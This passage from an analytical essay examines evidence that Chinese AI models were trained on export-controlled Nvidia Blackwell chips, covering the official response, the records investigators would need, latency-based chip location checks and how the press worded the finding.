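There is little public sign that officials have relied on DePue's work, and much of the official activity began earlier. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted a letter dated 11 November, the day before DePue published, in which senators asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China. They were responding to news about Megaspeed, which had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024.

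Four days after DePue's report, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of letting Chinese companies train advanced models on American chips through overseas companies. The traces fit that accusation, but it didn't depend on DePue's evidence, because Cantwell called the gap in the rules a "well-known loophole", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

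The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access on the same day as Cantwell's letter, four days after DePue's report. That is very little time to write such a rule, so officials had probably drafted most of it before they could have read the report.

### Records that would close the gaps

Investigators could settle most of the unresolved premises with ordinary business records. How easily they could get the records depends on who holds them and where.

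| Record | What it would settle | Who has it | Whether US authorities can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| License files | Premise 4: whether a license covered the transfer | BIS | They already have it |
| Purchase and shipping papers | Premises 3 and 5: who bought and sent the chips | Nvidia, server makers, resellers | Yes from US companies; abroad, often only with local help |
| Serial numbers | Premise 3: which shipment a chip came from | Nvidia, server makers, data centers | Sales records yes; inspections need access to the site |
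| Data center contracts | Premise 3: whether the developer rented or owned the chips | Operators, developers, lenders | Sometimes outside China; rarely inside |
| Network logs | Premise 3: where the users logged in from | Data centers, network companies | Sometimes, if nobody has deleted them |
| Training logs | Premises 1 and 2: which chips did the work | Developers, sometimes operators | Rarely, unless a developer releases them |
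| Location checks | Premise 3: where a chip was on a given date | Whoever runs the checks | Only if the checks were already running |

Premise 4 is the easiest for the government to check, because BIS can search its own files for a Blackwell license to any of the four companies. It is one of the hardest for the public, which has to guess from the absence of news.

US companies must generally keep export records for five years, and BIS can demand to see them. McGuire argues that investigators need to work with Nvidia and all of its customers to find out how many chips went to which data centers. Nvidia's records alone wouldn't be enough, because Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025.

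Megaspeed also shows why investigators have to check who is behind the company named on an invoice. In November 2023 its ownership passed to a new Singapore company, three weeks after the US tightened its rules on sales to Chinese-headquartered firms. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days later, McGuire writes. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers shipped them without a license because Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper.

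An accurate record of where chips are can also go out of date. In the smuggling route that The Information described for DeepSeek, server companies inspected the chips in foreign data centers before the chips were sent to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The inspection reports would have been accurate until the chips were moved.

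Records inside China are the hardest to get. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement without official approval. Some documents still become public, as the Shanghai and Qingyang loan papers did, but investigators can't count on getting them.

Location checks built into chips would help show where future models are trained. A trusted server would send a chip a message, and the chip would reply with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply would prove much less, because the delay could come from distance or from a bad connection.

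Such a check shows where a chip is, but not what it was doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) reviews proposals for monitoring the work itself, including tamper-proof enclosures, small components that monitor a chip's memory traffic, and taps on the network that connects the chips. It also proposes its own approach, which builds on the network methods. Records like these might let an investigator link a training run to a particular building.

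DePue's results could also help establish that link, because training logs often include the seed and DePue recovered the seeds of the Blackwell models. If investigators found a log in a Thai data center that contained Kimi K3's seed, they could connect the log to the published model, provided the seed was an unusual number. A common seed such as 42 would also match thousands of unrelated training runs.

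### How the press worded the finding

Most journalists dropped at least one premise to fit the argument into a headline. Besides Tom's Hardware and TechCrunch, the outlets that covered the story included the San Francisco news site SFist (Barmann, *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips*, 2026), Poland's Benchmark.pl (*Zakazane chipy NVIDII trafiły do Chin?*, 2026), Outlook India (*Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026) and Taiwan's SETN (*黃仁勳真完了？*, 2026).

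| Outlet | Wording | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | "trained using banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs", as an allegation | Premise 2, and premises 3 and 4 if "banned" means contraband |
| TechCrunch | "export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models" | Premise 2, and possibly premises 3 and 4 |
| SFist | "Were Trained on Nvidia Chips China Wasn't Supposed to Have" | Premises 2 and 3 |
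| Benchmark.pl | Did Nvidia's banned chips reach China? (translated) | Nothing, since it asks about premise 3 |
| Outlook India | "How Did They Get There?" | Little, though the models contain traces and not chips |
| SETN | Researcher catches "Chinese AI giants" using Nvidia's banned chips (translated) | Premises 3 and 4 if "banned" means contraband |

The TechCrunch wording is from the article's web address, which goes on to add "uh oh Jensen".

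Some of the articles are more careful than their headlines. Tom's Hardware wrote that Blackwell chips find their way into China "physically or virtually", which could include rental. Outlook India's summary mentions overseas data centers. SETN asked in its headline whether Huang is finished, but its summary cites experts who say that matching hardware doesn't mean a company obtained the chips illegally.

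Barmann quoted DePue's caveat about training but didn't mention rented chips. The article suggested, based on the findings, that Megaspeed and one of its executives may have gained illegal access to the Blackwell chips. The traces don't identify a supplier. The link came from that week's news that Huang had resigned over his relationship with the executive (he has since returned to Nvidia).

Barmann also wrote, incorrectly, that Nvidia was still allowed to sell China the H200 or Hopper chips used to train the earlier models. The US still banned H200 sales to China when developers trained most of those models.

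### DePue's own wording

Unemployment Labs' title appropriately uses "export-controlled" instead of "banned", which would imply that these particular chips were illegal. "Export-controlled" only describes a type of chip. The summary also says explicitly that the findings don't establish a violation.

DePue's wording about training is looser. Besides the phrase "read as Blackwell-trained", DePue writes that the companies "are using that hardware to create their AI models" and that Chinese labs "started training on Blackwell relatively recently". Both statements assume premise 2. Journalists who wrote that the models "were trained" on Blackwell therefore repeated DePue's headline findings but left out the caveat.

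The table of models has a subtler problem. A note under the Blackwell entries says that the chips need a license for export to China and that no such license has been reported. Both statements are correct, but they matter only if somebody exported the chips to China or to a Chinese company. A reader who sees the note beside each model could easily assume premise 3.

### Whether the caveats go too far or not far enough

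DePue's caveats may make the findings sound weaker than they are, because they treat each model's hardware as a separate mystery. Four companies have Blackwell traces, and only one of them needs to have used illegally supplied chips for there to have been a violation. If each had an independent 50% chance, as in the worked example, the chance of at least one violation would be

1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 94%

Even if each of the four companies had only a 17% chance of having broken the rules, the chance that at least one did would be 52% if the cases were independent. They aren't really independent, since cheap, lawful rental in Southeast Asia could explain all four. Still, it is much safer to claim that somebody broke the rules than that a particular company did.

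Other evidence of smuggling includes trade statistics, a serial number in Shanghai and Huang's own testimony. Together with the traces, this evidence makes it more likely than not that a violation lies behind at least one of these six models. The case is strongest for DeepSeek, because both public accounts of its Blackwell chips place them in China.

One argument that the coverage overstates the finding is that lawful rental was common. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP, in an article republished by China Money Network, that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." That was roughly right about ordinary rentals when developers trained these models, although the headquarters test also restricts who can receive a chip. Journalists who call the chips "banned" rule out lawful rental without evidence, and there is still no public evidence against it for MiniMax and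 Ant Group.

Any of the four companies that rented lawfully could dispel much of the suspicion by publishing its contract. But under the new rule, the company has a reason not to, because naming the data center could draw BIS's attention to a supplier it still needs.
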